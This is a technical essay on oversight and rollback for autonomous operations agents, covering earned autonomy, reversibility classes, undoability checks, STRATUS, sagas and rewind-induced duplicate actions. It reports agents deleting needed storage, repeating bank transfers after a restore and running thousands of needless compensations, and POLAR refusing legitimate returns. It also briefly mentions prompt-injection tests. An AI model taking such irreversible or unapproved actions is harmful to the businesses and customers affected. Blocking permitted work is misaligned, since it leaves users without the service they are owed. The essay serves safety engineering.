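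A new agent version has no track record of its own. If the team starts a new record each time, autonomy will rarely last, because AI companies release new models every few months. But carrying the whole record over means trusting the new version because of the old one's work. *Evidence-Governed Adoption* suggests sorting changes into risk tiers before testing them. After a small change to the prompt's wording, a team could reasonably keep the agent's autonomy if the new version does as well as the old one on replayed incidents of the same kind. After a change of model or wider permissions, the team should go back to approving each action for a while.

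An agent should lose autonomy much faster than it gains it. One harmful restart is enough reason to require approval for restarts again until someone understands what went wrong. The team also needs to keep checking a random sample of the actions the agent takes without approval. Otherwise harm that triggers no alarm goes uncounted, and unchecked actions look safer than they are.

### What the shop's agent could earn

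Restarting one copy of the order service is the easiest permission for the agent to earn. A bad restart loses a little work on one of 20 copies, so the shop can accept a loose upper bound on the rate of bad restarts. Thirty clean restarts, which give a bound of 9.5%, would be enough if a rule outside the agent also limits it to restarting one copy at a time.

The agent could earn permission to switch the logging setting between two or three values that engineers have already approved. A change counts as clean only if engineers later have the logs they need, so the shop may have to wait weeks before counting it. At three changes a month, thirty would take ten months. An engineer can approve each change in only a few seconds, so there is little reason to hurry.

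An agent shouldn't be allowed to delete volumes on its own just because it has a good record. The shop might delete ten volumes a year, and some jobs use a volume only once a year, so it could take a year to find out whether a single deletion was harmless.

For the payment requests, the shop should count each run of the script as one trial, even if the run resends 400 payments, because a wrong time range would affect all of them. Six clean runs would leave an upper bound of 39%, so the agent's record can't justify letting it resend a whole night's payments alone. The shop could still let the agent resend a handful without approval, up to a total the shop is willing to refund, provided the script first checks each order with the payment company.

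## Why rollback plans written in advance miss improvised actions

Switching back to an older agent version leaves the agent's changes in place, so someone still has to undo them. In an ordinary release, the team writes a rollback plan, and ideally tests it, before making the change. The plan often looks trivial because the pipeline only has to reinstall the previous version, but it works because engineers designed the release to support it, which an improvising agent has not done for its changes.

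### The work behind an ordinary rollback

Software that worked last week can fail when a team reinstalls it today, because the data has changed. Sandeep Pokkunuri, an engineer at Amazon, explains in an article for AWS that the most common obstacle to a rollback is a change of protocol, the format in which programs store data or exchange messages. Suppose a new version starts compressing the data it writes to disk. The old version doesn't decompress that data, so reinstalling it causes errors.

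Amazon avoids this by splitting the change into two releases. In Pokkunuri's example, a service with many servers stores its data as XML, and the team wants to switch to JSON. In a single release, the updated servers would start writing JSON while the rest could read only XML, so the service would fail before anyone tried to roll back. The team therefore releases an intermediate version first.

| Version | Reads | Writes |
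|---|---|---|
| V1, the starting point | XML | XML |
| V2, the "Prepare" phase | XML and JSON | XML |
| V3, the "Activate" phase | XML and JSON | JSON |

The team can return from V2 to V1 because no server has written any JSON yet, and from V3 to V2 because V2 reads both formats, but it can't return from V3 to V1. It therefore waits between the two phases, usually for a few days, until it is confident it won't need V1 again. It also checks that every server has reached V2. Many deployment tools report success once a minimum number of servers are healthy, but any server still on V1 would fail when it tried to read a JSON file. The code that reads XML has to stay until another program has rewritten all the old data.

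Even a one-number edit may need to be rolled out in two steps. Suppose servers send each other a "heartbeat" message every five seconds and close the connection if none arrives in time. If a release raises the interval to ten seconds, the updated servers send too slowly for the others, which start dropping connections. The safe order is to make every server tolerate a ten-second interval, then slow the heartbeats. An agent could easily make the edit in one step during an incident.

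Such problems are hard to spot by reading code, so Amazon tests rollbacks as well as deployments. In an upgrade-downgrade test, the team deploys the new version to about half of a test environment, so that both versions run side by side. It then completes the deployment and rolls back in the same steps until every server runs the old version. Each stage lasts long enough for every API, background workflow and batch job to run at least once. The accounting job in the invented shop runs only on Sundays, so a stage there could take a week unless somebody started the job by hand.

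The test environment has to run the old and new versions together, as production does during a deployment. Amazon missed two faults because its tests didn't do this. In one case, each service in the test environment had only one server, and in the other, the team had updated all the test servers at once to save time. The order of steps matters too. When a data format changes, Amazon generally updates the programs that read the data before those that write it, and reverses that order when rolling back.

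### What an improvised sequence lacks

After an agent improvises, there is often no known earlier version to reinstall. A record of the shop's state just before the agent's first command would capture it during an outage, and restoring that state would fill the disk again. The engineer probably wants to undo two or three of the agent's changes and keep the rest.

When an agent improvises a change, nobody has tested the order for undoing its steps. *Automatic Undo for Cloud Management via AI Planning* (Weber, Wada and colleagues, 2012) reports that undoing steps one by one from last to first doesn't work on Amazon's cloud. For example, an agent might create a scaling rule, which sets how many machines should be running and starts new ones when there are too few. If an engineer later shuts down the extra machines, the rule replaces them, so the engineer has to remove the rule first. Similarly,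 a storage volume that is easy to attach to a running machine may not be easy to detach while the machine runs.

Third, no one has made sure in advance that the change is compatible with the older code. Suppose the shop's agent frees disk space by switching on compression for stored orders, and an hour later an engineer switches it off. If the older code can't read compressed data, every order from that hour becomes unreadable. A human team would have found this problem in an upgrade-downgrade test or avoided it with a Prepare phase of several days, but an outage leaves no time for either.

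An agent can write a rollback plan for each command just before running it, and Amazon's Ops Agent attaches undo steps to its proposals. For a one-off change, though, the undo steps are also new.

### Asking before each action

Several researchers have proposed checking, before every action, whether the agent could undo it, and using the answer to decide whether the agent may go ahead alone. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) gives the most detailed version, which sorts actions into five reversibility classes.

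| Class | What it means | Suggested policy |
|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | The action changes nothing outside the agent | Act |
| R1, restorable | The agent can bring back the exact earlier state | Act, then notify someone |
| R2, compensable | A known further action leads to an acceptable equivalent at a limited, predictable cost | Ask, or stay within an agreed budget |
| R3, hard to recover | Recovery needs another person, an outside process or open-ended effort; this class also covers changes to access, credentials and availability | Ask every time |
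| R4, irreversible | Nothing can recall or offset the effect | Never act alone |

R1 has the strictest requirements because it is the only class in which an agent may change something without asking. Someone must have recorded the earlier state in full, the agent must be able to restore it with its existing permissions and without anyone else's help, and no outsider may have seen, received or acted on the changed state. For example, if an agent opens a private storage area to the internet for ten minutes, it can restore the setting, but anyone who copied the files still has them. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) likewise recommends describing an undo by its consequences, since reverting a file on one machine doesn't retract a release that has already gone out.

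Some agent software can rewind the agent itself, which is easy to mistake for undoing the agent's actions. *Revisable by Design* (2026) distinguishes the agent's context, which software can always cut back to an earlier point, from the outside world, which it can restore only in part. After a rewind, the agent's context may contain no record of a deletion that is still in effect.

Reversibility is also different from severity. A restart that interrupts every order for two minutes may be fully recoverable and still cost the shop a lot of money. Waghmare and Sufi therefore intend the classes to be used alongside permissions and other limits.

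### A registry of tools

Looking up a tool's class is fast if somebody has already assigned it. Waghmare and Sufi built a registry of 536 tools from 20 servers that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to other software. They put 333 of the tools (62.1%) in R0, the class for tools that change nothing, and 115 (21.5%) in R4, the irreversible class. The other 88 are in R1, R2 and R3. By this count, more than half of the 203 tools that can change something are irreversible, and only 31 are restorable.

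A tool's starting class reflects the worst it can do. Written rules can lower the class when the arguments clearly limit the effect, such as when a file-editing tool is called only for a preview. An operator can also lower a class to R1 by having software save the earlier state first. If the save fails, the original class applies. Any call that doesn't match the registry counts as R4.

That last default is sensible but awkward for improvising agents. Many work through one general tool that runs whatever command they compose. The registry can record little about such a tool except that it might do anything, so the agent would have to ask before almost every command. Rules for particular commands would help, but Waghmare and Sufi haven't shown that their classifier can reliably judge arbitrary scripts or database queries.

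MCP already lets a tool's developer attach hints, such as "read-only" or "destructive", but these don't make a registry unnecessary. When Waghmare and Sufi translated the hints into their classes, the hints didn't match the registry for 118 of the 481 tools they could compare (24.5%). The hints were stricter in 85 cases and more lenient in 33. Some of the mismatches were unavoidable, because no combination of hints means "compensable". But ten tools that the registry classifies as irreversible had hints that marked them as read-only. Relying on the hints would have let 20 tools run without the approval that the registry requires, and would have required approval for 41 tools for which the registry does not require it.

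However, the registry isn't a reliable standard for judging the hints. Its labels are drafts that Waghmare wrote with AI assistance, and when Sufi reviewed 150 of them, 75 of the 148 resulting ratings (50.7%) matched. Sufi rated 67 tools higher than the registry did and six lower. The review wasn't independent either, because Sufi is a coauthor and approved an AI system's suggestions in batches for 139 of the ratings.

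The 50.7% match rate exaggerates the disagreement across the whole registry, because the sample included every R1 and R2 tool but only a tenth of the R0 tools, which are easier to classify. Weighting the classes by how common they are would raise it to roughly three in four. But of the 31 tools that the registry puts in R1, Sufi agreed on one and rated the other 30 higher. Much of this disagreement may come from different assumptions, such as whether an outsider could have seen the change. Even so, the two people who invented the scheme rarely agreed on which changes an agent may safely make alone, and an operations team can expect to argue about the same class.

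### When somebody else has changed the data since

A recorded earlier state and permission to restore it are still not enough if another person or program has changed the same data since the agent did, and those later changes are worth keeping. Waghmare and Sufi tested this with small text files. An agent edited a file, a colleague sometimes edited it afterwards, and then they tried to remove the agent's edit using one of three methods.

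| What happened after the agent's edit | Restore the saved copy | Restore only if the file is unchanged | Merge the versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Removes the agent's edit | Removes the agent's edit | Removes the agent's edit |
| A colleague edited another paragraph | Erases the colleague's work | Stops and leaves the file alone | Removes only the agent's edit |
| A colleague edited the same line | Erases the colleague's work | Stops and leaves the file alone | Stops and leaves the file alone |

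Each result was the same for all four versions of the file. Restoring the saved copy always brought back the original file exactly, so a test that only compared the restored file with the original would have passed even when the restore destroyed the colleague's paragraph.

Git, which most programmers use to keep versions of their files, has a standard command for undoing the latest commit, or saved change. In an ordinary case, the command undid the agent's commit. When a contributor had added a commit after the agent's, it undid the contributor's commit instead, although the contributor's file stayed on the disk. The undo also failed, less obviously, when the agent's commit completed a merge of two lines of work, because it restored the files but not Git's record that a merge was under way. The registry had classed this tool as R1.

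In SQLite, a small database program, the agent created a table and the undo deleted it. If someone had added a row in between, that row was deleted too, and the database then looked exactly as it had before the agent started. A conditional undo, used when the agent had overwritten a value, worked better. It restored the old value only if the row still contained what the agent had written, so it still worked when other rows had changed and did nothing if someone had since edited the same row.

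An undo therefore needs a check like the commit guard that protects the original action. It succeeds only if the agent's mistake is gone and later work is still there. If the shop's agent damages some orders at 3:00 and an engineer restores the 3:00 copy of the database at 3:40, the shop loses every order customers placed in those 40 minutes.

The experiments included 32 trials on Git and SQLite and 48 on files. All the cases were chosen to test particular claims, so the results don't show how often an undo fails in practice. The later edit was also always complete before the undo began, so the experiments didn't test a change made between the check and the undo, which a customer could make to a row in a busy database.

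### The number of requests for approval

Reversibility classes could let an agent make restorable changes without asking, but they may not reduce how often engineers are interrupted. Waghmare and Sufi estimated how often different policies would have stopped an agent, using recordings of an older model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, doing office and customer-service tasks. In 1,209 harmless runs, their system would have asked for approval 1,904 times, compared with 1,895 times for a simple rule that asks before anything except reading.

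The classes therefore saved nothing, apparently because so few of the registry's tools that change anything are restorable. Saving a copy first didn't help much in these recordings either. It removed only one of the 1,904 requests because the agent seldom edited private files. A system that manages servers would probably have more settings that an agent could save and restore, but nobody has measured this.

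The system did catch more attacks than the simple rule. In 29 of the recorded runs with hidden malicious instructions, the researchers could identify the action that achieved the attacker's goal. The system would have requested approval before all 29 actions, while the simple rule would have done so before 18. The other 11 depended on treating a web page visit as a possible data leak, which has little to do with whether an agent can undo a repair. A tired reviewer might still have approved any of these actions, so the counts don't show how many attacks would have been prevented.

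### Working out the way back

Software can search for a sequence of commands that would undo the action, instead of looking up a class. Weber and colleagues did this for Amazon's cloud long before language-model agents existed. They used AI planning, which takes a starting state, a goal and a list of possible actions with their conditions and effects, then searches for a sequence of actions that leads from the starting state to the goal.

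*Supporting Undoability in Systems Operations* (2013) uses a planner to check whether an operation is undoable. For each state in which someone could run the operation, the software works out the resulting state, and the planner searches for a way back. If it finds none, the operation isn't undoable. Checking the 35 AWS actions that Weber and colleagues described meant solving 1,330 planning problems, which took 11 seconds. The software can also check only the current state just before an action, which suits an improvising agent better because a change that is undoable now may not be later. Carrying out a plan takes longer than finding it, and one with ten steps took about 145 seconds to run.

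Whether an action can be undone depends on what counts as the same state. Starting a stopped machine doesn't quite reverse stopping it, because the machine may come back with a different network address. CSIRO (2014), the Australian research agency that offered the resulting undo tool, says that most things can be undone if the user disregards details such as public names, internal addresses and start times. That may be fine unless another program has the old address in its settings. Wada and Weber (2016), in the patent *Checking Undoability of an API-Controlled Computing System*, give the example of a user who replaces a terminated machine with another from the same image, but may never get the old identifier or public name back. So the same action can be undone for one customer but not for another. The check also assumed that deleting a resource only hid it until the user confirmed the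 deletion.

Daum, Torralba and colleagues, including Weber, found in *Practical Undoability Checking via Contingent Planning* (2016) that the 2013 check didn't fully provide the formal guarantee promised for operations that pass. To save time, it examined only some of the possible states, so it could miss one from which there was no way back. They replaced it with a method that covers all the states in the model at once and produces plans that can branch, for example "if the machine was attached to a network, reattach it". The new method took about 15 seconds on the same AWS actions and classified all of them correctly. One of them, creating a scaling group, was not undoable, though a user could always reach a state at least as good as the earlier one.

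Such a guarantee covers whole sequences, because an agent that can undo every operation from every state can undo any series of them by working back one step at a time. A list of classes doesn't ensure this, since actions that are each labelled R1 may not be reversible as a series. For example, the shop's agent might save the old logging setting in a temporary file and then clear the temporary files in its next step, deleting the copy it needs to restore the setting.

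But the guarantee applies only to what the model includes. The AWS model recorded whether a volume existed and which machine it was attached to, but not the data on it, and it covered only a small part of Amazon's cloud. The method also looks for a way back to an earlier state without checking who has changed the system since, so a rollback could remove a colleague's changes along with the agent's.

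### POLAR

Kang, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *POLAR*, apply the same idea to language-model agents. A person first describes how each tool's effects can be reversed, using five kinds of relation. A tool may have an exact inverse, undo itself while some condition holds, or have a partial remedy with a known loss. The other two kinds are irreversible: the tool uses up something that can't be replaced, or it has an effect outside the system. Before each change, POLAR searches these descriptions for a sequence *π* of undo steps *u*, and scores the sequence by its weakest step:

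*φ*(*π*) = min *φ*(*u*), for all steps *u* in *π*

An exact inverse scores close to 1 and an irreversible step scores 0. A partial remedy scores *w* × (1 − *loss*), where *w* is the author's confidence in the description. For example, a confidence of 0.95 and a loss of 0.1 give a score of 0.855. Taking the lowest step score prevents four easily reversed steps from hiding one that can't be undone. In the main tests, POLAR refused any action that scored below 0.80.

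Kang and colleagues tested POLAR with six small and medium-sized models on simulated customer service for an airline, a shop and a telephone company. POLAR raised the agent's average task score in eight of the 18 combinations of model and company. On airline tasks, the score rose by 0.11 to 0.18 points, on a scale from 0 to 1, for the four weaker models and fell for the two strongest. In the shop, one of the stronger models fell from 0.455 to 0.213. POLAR often blocked returns and exchanges there, which it defines as irreversible but customers legitimately request.

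The more damaging result came from a simplified version that recognised only exact inverses. The airline's tools have none, so this version blocked almost every change. It raised the score by 0.087, compared with 0.080 for the full version in the same tests. Perhaps doing nothing was often the right answer on the airline tasks. Either way, the experiment gives no evidence that searching for an undo sequence works better than refusing to act. Kang and colleagues acknowledge this and note that task scores don't measure prevented harm. POLAR never ran the undo sequences it found, so nobody knows how many would have worked.

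A declared list and a computed inverse both depend on people describing each tool's effects correctly. The list takes less work to use and is easier to audit. Computing an inverse suits improvised work better because it can account for the current state and the steps the agent has already taken. A team could look up an action's class first and search for an inverse only when the class depends on the circumstances. But Waghmare and Sufi didn't test that combination, and neither approach has been shown to reduce harm in a production system.

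### Classifying the shop's repairs

For the order service, the classes might look like this on the night of the incident.

| Action | Class that night | What would change it |
|---|---|---|
| Restart one copy | R2, since a fresh copy does the same work and the loss is limited to work in memory | R3 if it is the last healthy copy or only a person can start it again |
| Change the logging setting | R1, since the agent can record the old value and write it back | R4 if the shop has to keep the log lines that the copies no longer write |
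| Delete the volume | R4, since there is no other copy of the data | R2 if the agent can restore a recent backup itself, R3 if another team has to do it |
| Resend the payment requests | R3 for all 400, since staff may have to settle complaints one by one | R2 for a handful, with an agreed budget for refunds |

A strict reading of the scheme puts any change to availability in R3, including the restart. The shop could record an exception, because losing one copy out of 20 hardly affects customers, especially while all 20 are rejecting orders. The exception shouldn't apply during a busy sale with three copies left.

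The logging setting is R1 only as long as nobody else changes it. If a colleague changes it at 3:20 and the agent restores the value from 3:00 at 3:30, the agent overwrites the colleague's change. The agent should restore the old value only if the setting still has the value the agent gave it.

The class of the payments depends on the number of requests, even when the command is the same. Refunding five customers who were charged twice is a small, predictable expense. If 400 were charged twice, some may have gone overdrawn, and the shop can't know in advance what it will cost to put that right.

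A backup moves the deletion out of R4 only while the backup exists. Suppose the shop keeps backups for three days and the agent deletes the volume on a Tuesday night. Nobody looks for the data until the accounting job fails on Sunday, and by then the backup is gone too. So the shop should classify the deletion by whether it could still restore the volume on Sunday.

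## Building the undo path while the agent works

Nobody can write a rollback plan for commands that an agent hasn't chosen yet, but software can prepare to reverse each command just before it runs. It saves the state that the command will change, lets the agent act, checks the system's health, and then keeps the change or restores the saved state. Each command gets its own undo step, so this method can cover an improvised sequence as well as a planned one. The protection depends on what the software saves and what the health check measures.

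### Rewind, repair and replay

*Undo for Operators* (Brown and Patterson, 2003) describes an undo system for the human operators of an email server. Operator error caused roughly 20% to 50% of system outages, according to studies at the time. With this system, the operator rewinds the whole server, including the operating system, to a moment before the mistake and makes whatever repairs seem right. The system then replays what users did after that moment.

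Suppose an operator misconfigures a spam filter and the server discards good mail for three hours. Restoring an earlier backup would bring back the old filter but not the lost mail. With replay, the server receives the mail again and passes it through the corrected filter. Replay is possible because a proxy, a program between the users and the server, records every request that changes something. It records what the user asked for, such as deleting a certain message, because the faulty server may have done something else.

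Rewinding restores all the stored data, so it doesn't matter which commands did the damage or in what order. Brown and Patterson also put no limits on the repair, because the most confusing problems are often ones nobody has seen before. Both choices suit an agent that improvises. Replay can also recover later writes. If an engineer restores the shop's 3:00 database at 3:40, replay can re-enter the orders from those 40 minutes.

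Replay can also contradict what people have already seen. A user may have read a message that the corrected filter now removes, so the undo system has to detect and compensate for such conflicts. In the shop, replaying an order must not send its payment request again. The prototype rewound one email server as a whole, but rewinding an entire shop because an agent changed one setting would disturb every customer, so it makes sense to save and restore individual resources where possible.

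### A transaction in STRATUS

STRATUS, which Chen, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *STRATUS*, built to repair applications on Kubernetes, works this way. It has separate agents for detecting a fault, diagnosing it, repairing it and undoing a failed repair. The detection and diagnosis agents can only read. The repair agent works in transactions, which are groups of commands that STRATUS keeps or reverses as a whole:

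1. The repair agent takes a lock, so that no other agent can change the system at the same time.
2. STRATUS records the state of the system and calculates how unhealthy it is.
3. The agent runs at most *K* = 20 commands, with a dry run first where Kubernetes offers one. STRATUS saves the earlier state of each resource that the agent changes.
4. STRATUS calculates the system's health again. It keeps the changes if health is no worse, and otherwise the undo agent reverses them all.

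The saved states go onto a stack, a list from which the undo agent takes the newest entry first. If an agent changes a setting from 3 to 5 and then to 8, the stack holds a 3 with a 5 on top. Restoring the 5 and then the 3 brings back the original value, but the opposite order would leave the setting at 5.

Kubernetes makes changes fairly easy to undo. Like an infrastructure-as-code tool, it works from a description of the desired state, so restoring an old description is often enough. STRATUS is supposed to refuse any action that can't be undone, or to make it reversible, for example by moving a file to a backup volume instead of deleting it.

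The 20-command limit restricts how long the agent holds the lock and how much there is to reverse. Chen and colleagues chose it after tests in which success rates levelled off at about 15 steps.

### The severity score

STRATUS measures health with a severity score:

*μ* = *w*₁ × alerts + *w*₂ × service violations + *w*₃ × lost capacity

Service violations are broken promises about the service, such as a maximum response time, and lost capacity is the number of unhealthy machines. The weights *w*₁, *w*₂ and *w*₃ are positive numbers that the team chooses. If the whole system is unavailable, *μ* is infinite. STRATUS keeps a transaction only if

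*μ*(after) ≤ *μ*(before)

Chen and colleagues call the resulting guarantee Transactional No-Regression. Between transactions, severity never exceeds its level when STRATUS detected the fault. They prove this by a short induction.

Severity starts at *b*. If it is at most *b* before a transaction, it is also at most *b* afterward. STRATUS keeps a transaction only if severity has not risen, and reversing one returns the system to its earlier state. Agents that only read don't change severity. Severity is therefore at most *b* after every transaction.

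The rule doesn't require improvement. A transaction that leaves severity at 6 passes, so an agent can accumulate useless changes as long as none of them raises the score.

### What undo added in tests

Chen and colleagues tested how much undo helps on the 13 repair problems in AIOpsLab, using OpenAI's GPT-4o. They compared the full system with a version that made only one attempt and a version that retried without first undoing its failed attempt.

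| Version | Problems solved | Average time | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undo and retry | 9 of 13 | 812 seconds | $0.88 |
| Retry without undo | 3 of 13 | 1,222 seconds | $0.93 |
| No retry | 2 of 13 | 73 seconds | $0.16 |

Retrying from wherever the last attempt ended solved only one more problem than not retrying. In one recorded run, for example, several databases couldn't start because a storage class, a named description of how to create disks, was missing. The agent created one with the right name but the wrong disk provider. Kubernetes doesn't allow changes to the provider of an existing storage class, so it would have rejected a corrected version. The undo agent deleted the faulty class, which freed the name for the next attempt.

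In that run, STRATUS undid the attempt because the fault remained, a stricter test than whether severity had risen. If the other runs worked the same way, the experiment is better evidence for giving each attempt a clean start than for the severity rule.

Thirteen problems is also a very small sample. If undo made no difference, a gap of six or more problems would still appear by chance about 5% of the time. The score of 9 out of 13 came from the best of five settings for the randomness of the model's output. Across those settings, the success rate ranged from 33% to 69%.

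On a second benchmark, ITBench, undo didn't help STRATUS, which solved 9 of 18 problems with or without it. STRATUS dealt with eight problems by restarting the failing parts, which worked because the benchmark's injected faults disappeared after a restart. A restart wouldn't fix a wrong setting or a broken disk, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the approach may not work on real faults.

Nobody appears to have repeated the comparison with a current model. A stronger model would probably need fewer attempts, so it would have fewer failures to undo, but those failures might be more elaborate and harder to clean up.

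STRATUS always goes back to the start of the attempt, even if only the sixth step was wrong. *Revisable by Design* proposes going back only as far as the earliest action that conflicts with what the user now wants. In 1,008 runs with simulated tools, this approach gave results about as good as starting over and wasted roughly one-fifteenth as many steps. However, those tests involved users who changed their minds, so the conflict was known. An agent whose repair has failed usually has to guess which step was wrong.

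### Where the guarantee falls short

The proof covers severity between transactions, but within a transaction severity can rise without limit. In one example from Chen and colleagues, moving work off a faulty machine raises the score from 12 to 18 before it falls to 9. In another, a faulty software image raises it from 15 to 24 and then to 30, after which STRATUS reverses the change and the score returns to 15. These intermediate scores, which the paper calls hidden, are hidden only from the other agents.

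Customers keep sending requests while a transaction runs. If each command takes 15 seconds, a transaction of 20 commands lasts five minutes. STRATUS can retry nine times, so the shop could have ten bad periods, 50 minutes in total, without breaking the guarantee. The guarantee permits even a complete outage if the undo agent ends it. A team could reduce this harm by measuring severity after every command and stopping when it reaches a fixed limit, although some good repairs have to make things worse for a moment.

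The proof also assumes that undo restores the earlier state exactly. If each reversal can instead leave severity up to *e* points higher than before, severity can rise from *b* to *b* + *ne* over *n* reversed attempts. This can happen because STRATUS compares each new transaction with the already damaged system. For example, ten failed attempts that each add one point could raise severity from 6 to 16.

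Chen and colleagues concede that some application data and some effects on outside systems still can't be perfectly undone. Their lock stops other agents from making changes, but customers, engineers and Kubernetes itself still can, so a reversal can erase changes made after the agent's own. Waghmare and Sufi would want evidence that the recovery path works before letting an agent rely on it, but STRATUS doesn't test a reversal until one is needed.

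The severity score can also change for reasons unrelated to the agent. In the benchmark Tian and colleagues built, faults arrive without notice and can overlap, as they do in production. STRATUS reverses a good repair if a second fault begins during the repair and raises the score, and it keeps a harmful change if an unrelated fault clears during the change and lowers the score.

The most serious gap is that *μ* has no term for lost data. Suppose the shop sets all three weights to 1, and the agent deletes the storage volume it believes is unused. The deletion frees space, and orders work again.

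| | Before the deletion | After the deletion |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts | 3 | 1 |
| Service violations | 2 | 0 |
| Unhealthy machines | 1 | 0 |
| Severity *μ* | 6 | 1 |

STRATUS keeps the deletion because *μ* falls from 6 to 1. The accounting job fails on Sunday, long after the transaction has ended. Different positive weights wouldn't help, because all three counts fall and *μ* falls with them.

A rule against destructive actions would have to block a volume deletion before it ran. STRATUS's published list of blocked commands includes only one destructive operation, deleting a namespace (a named group of Kubernetes resources). If nobody has marked volume deletion as destructive, the undo agent may have only the volume's saved description, which lets it create a new volume with the same name and size but without the data.

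Copying the data first would make the deletion reversible. But a copy that counts toward the same storage quota would take up the space the agent was trying to free, so the shop would need to store the copy elsewhere. Copying a large volume could also prolong the outage.

A different score, calculated before the agent acts, has a similar weakness. *Can AI Remediate Backend Failures Safely?* defines the rollback confidence of an action as

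*RC* = 1 − (*B* / *B*max) × (1 − *r*)

where *B* is the simulated blast radius, *B*max is the largest blast radius among the actions under consideration, and *r* is how easily a person or program can reverse that type of action. Based on 30 repairs that people had labelled, *r* is 0.90 for restoring an old configuration and 0.10 for a restart. By default, an action runs without human review if *RC* is at least 0.6. If a team added volume deletion with *r* = 0, the simulation would probably find that no running service needs the volume. *B* would then be close to 0 and *RC* close to 1, so the deletion would run automatically.

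### Sagas

Restoring a saved state also fails when the effect is in somebody else's system, as the shop can't restore the payment company's database. For such cases, software engineers use *sagas*, which *From Proposal to Verified Effect* (2026) traces to a 1987 paper by Garcia-Molina and Salem. A saga breaks a long task into steps that take effect one at a time, and pairs each step with a compensating action. If a later step fails, the software runs the compensating actions for the completed steps, normally in reverse order.

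For example, a travel agent program books a flight and a hotel but can't get a car, so it cancels the hotel and then the flight. Other people could see the bookings in the meantime, and the hotel may have turned away another guest or may charge a cancellation fee. *Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution* (2026) points out that compensation doesn't have to reverse every outside consequence.

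Developers traditionally write a saga in advance, because they know which steps the program will take. An improvising agent decides its steps along the way, so something else has to choose the compensating actions and their order. SagaLLM, which Chang and Geng described in 2025, has a language model write a complete plan with a compensating action for each step. After a person approves the plan, the model turns it into a program. If the program runs into a problem the plan didn't cover, SagaLLM plans again.

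*Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (Perera, Hapuarachchi and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that needs no advance plan. RAC records every tool call in a permanent log while the agent works. When a call fails, RAC retries it if the error looks temporary, then looks for another tool that could do the same job. If neither works, it uses the log to trace dependencies between steps and compensates for the dependent steps first. It then reports to the agent what failed and what it has undone. Developers can specify the compensating actions, or a language model can pick them from the available tools.

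Perera and colleagues compared RAC and SagaLLM on five planning tasks whose instructions mentioned the failures in advance. RAC used 9,000 to 33,000 tokens (the units of text that a model reads and writes) per task and took 14 to 32 seconds. SagaLLM used 52,000 to 250,000 tokens and took two to eleven minutes. But a plain agent with no recovery system also solved all five, using 3,000 to 24,000 tokens, so these tasks are a poor test of compensation.

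The results for customer-service tasks were closer. RAC and SagaLLM both scored at least 97% on tasks for an airline, a shop and a telephone company. However, the benchmark also counts a justified handover to a human as a success, and SagaLLM completed only 2% of the telephone company's tasks itself. RAC completed 99% of them, but used 176,000 tokens per task, compared with 100,000 for SagaLLM.

Three more tasks had failures that the instructions didn't mention, which makes them more like an outage. Two involved scheduling jobs on machines that broke down, temporarily or for good. In the third, the agent had to book flights for three people, but the last booking always failed and it had to cancel the other two. Perera and colleagues ran each task three times with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and later repeated the tasks with OpenAI's GPT-5.4.

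| Successful runs | Plain agent | Agent with recovery instructions | SagaLLM | RAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temporary breakdown, Gemini | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Permanent breakdown, Gemini | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Third booking fails, Gemini | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| All three tasks, Gemini | 0 of 9 | 3 of 9 | 4 of 9 | 8 of 9 |
| All three tasks, GPT-5.4 | 3 of 9 | 6 of 9 | 1 of 9 | 6 of 9 |

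RAC did best with the weaker model. With GPT-5.4, an agent given only recovery instructions did as well as RAC, and no system managed the flight bookings even once. A separate log may therefore raise the success rate less as models improve. It still has the advantage of recording what happened without relying on the model's memory.

SagaLLM's weakness was repeated planning. In one task with a permanent breakdown, the researchers removed its limits, and it went through ten rounds of planning, ran about 34,000 needless compensating actions and used 5 million tokens before it stopped. In a real system, each of those actions could have cancelled something a customer wanted.

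The comparison may be unfair to SagaLLM because Perera and colleagues couldn't get its published code to work, received no reply from its authors, and repaired it themselves. Their results also conflict on P6, one of the five planning tasks. RAC solved it in all three runs according to one table but in only one of three according to another, apparently with the same model.

When RAC can't find a compensating action for a tool, it also treats the tool as having no side effects. This is risky because a rollback would skip a command that permanently deletes a volume, just as it would skip one that lists volumes. Waghmare and Sufi's default of treating an unknown tool as irreversible is safer. If a compensating action fails, RAC stops and reports the error, so an engineer may have to finish the rollback by hand.

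### Restoring the agent's memory

Rewinding an agent doesn't undo its changes to the outside world, so the agent can lose track of what it has done. According to *Rewind sessions for agents*, from Google's Agent Development Kit, the model "effectively forgets" the requests the user has undone. Anthropic's Claude Code can also restore files, but it tracks changes made through its file-editing tools, according to *Rewind file changes with checkpointing*. Restoring those files can't bring back a deleted cloud volume.

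An agent that has forgotten an action may repeat it. In *ACRFence*, Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) had an agent make a transfer at a simulated bank, then restored the agent to a saved point just before the transfer. The agent repeated the transfer in all ten trials, but in none of the ten trials without a restore.

The bank did check for duplicates, using a reference number as an idempotency key. An ordinary program would have sent the same number again, but the restored agent rewrote its request with a new number, so the bank accepted it as a new payment. Zheng and colleagues also collected user reports of repeated or leftover side effects in 12 agent tools, including emails sent twice and customers charged twice. They propose a log of irreversible actions that software checks after every restore, but they haven't built it.

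An agent that crashes partway through a task can repeat or skip an action, however often it saves its memory. Suppose it makes a payment and then saves a record of it. If it crashes between the two steps, it restarts with no record of the payment and pays again. If it saves the record first, a crash before the payment leaves the customer's order unpaid but recorded as paid. *Safe to Resume?* (2026) concludes that neither order is enough and that the agent needs outside help, such as a lasting record of completed actions or a receiving service that detects repeats.

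The same uncertainty arises when the network loses a reply, even if nothing has been restored. *UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 12 kinds of work, including payments, database changes and messages. The agents completed 83.5% of the tasks when nothing went wrong. In each lost-reply trial, the action succeeded but the agent received an error. On the tasks they could do, the agents recovered correctly only 46.7% of the time. Simply trying again caused a duplicate in 53.3% of trials.

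Idempotency keys lowered that figure only to 45.4%, because only three of the 12 services used them. On those three, agents with keys recovered every time and never created a duplicate. An agent-side log hardly helped (51.7% duplicates), because it couldn't show whether the other system had acted. The agents ran on two small Llama models. A stronger model might check before retrying, but no model can tell from a timeout alone whether the payment went through.

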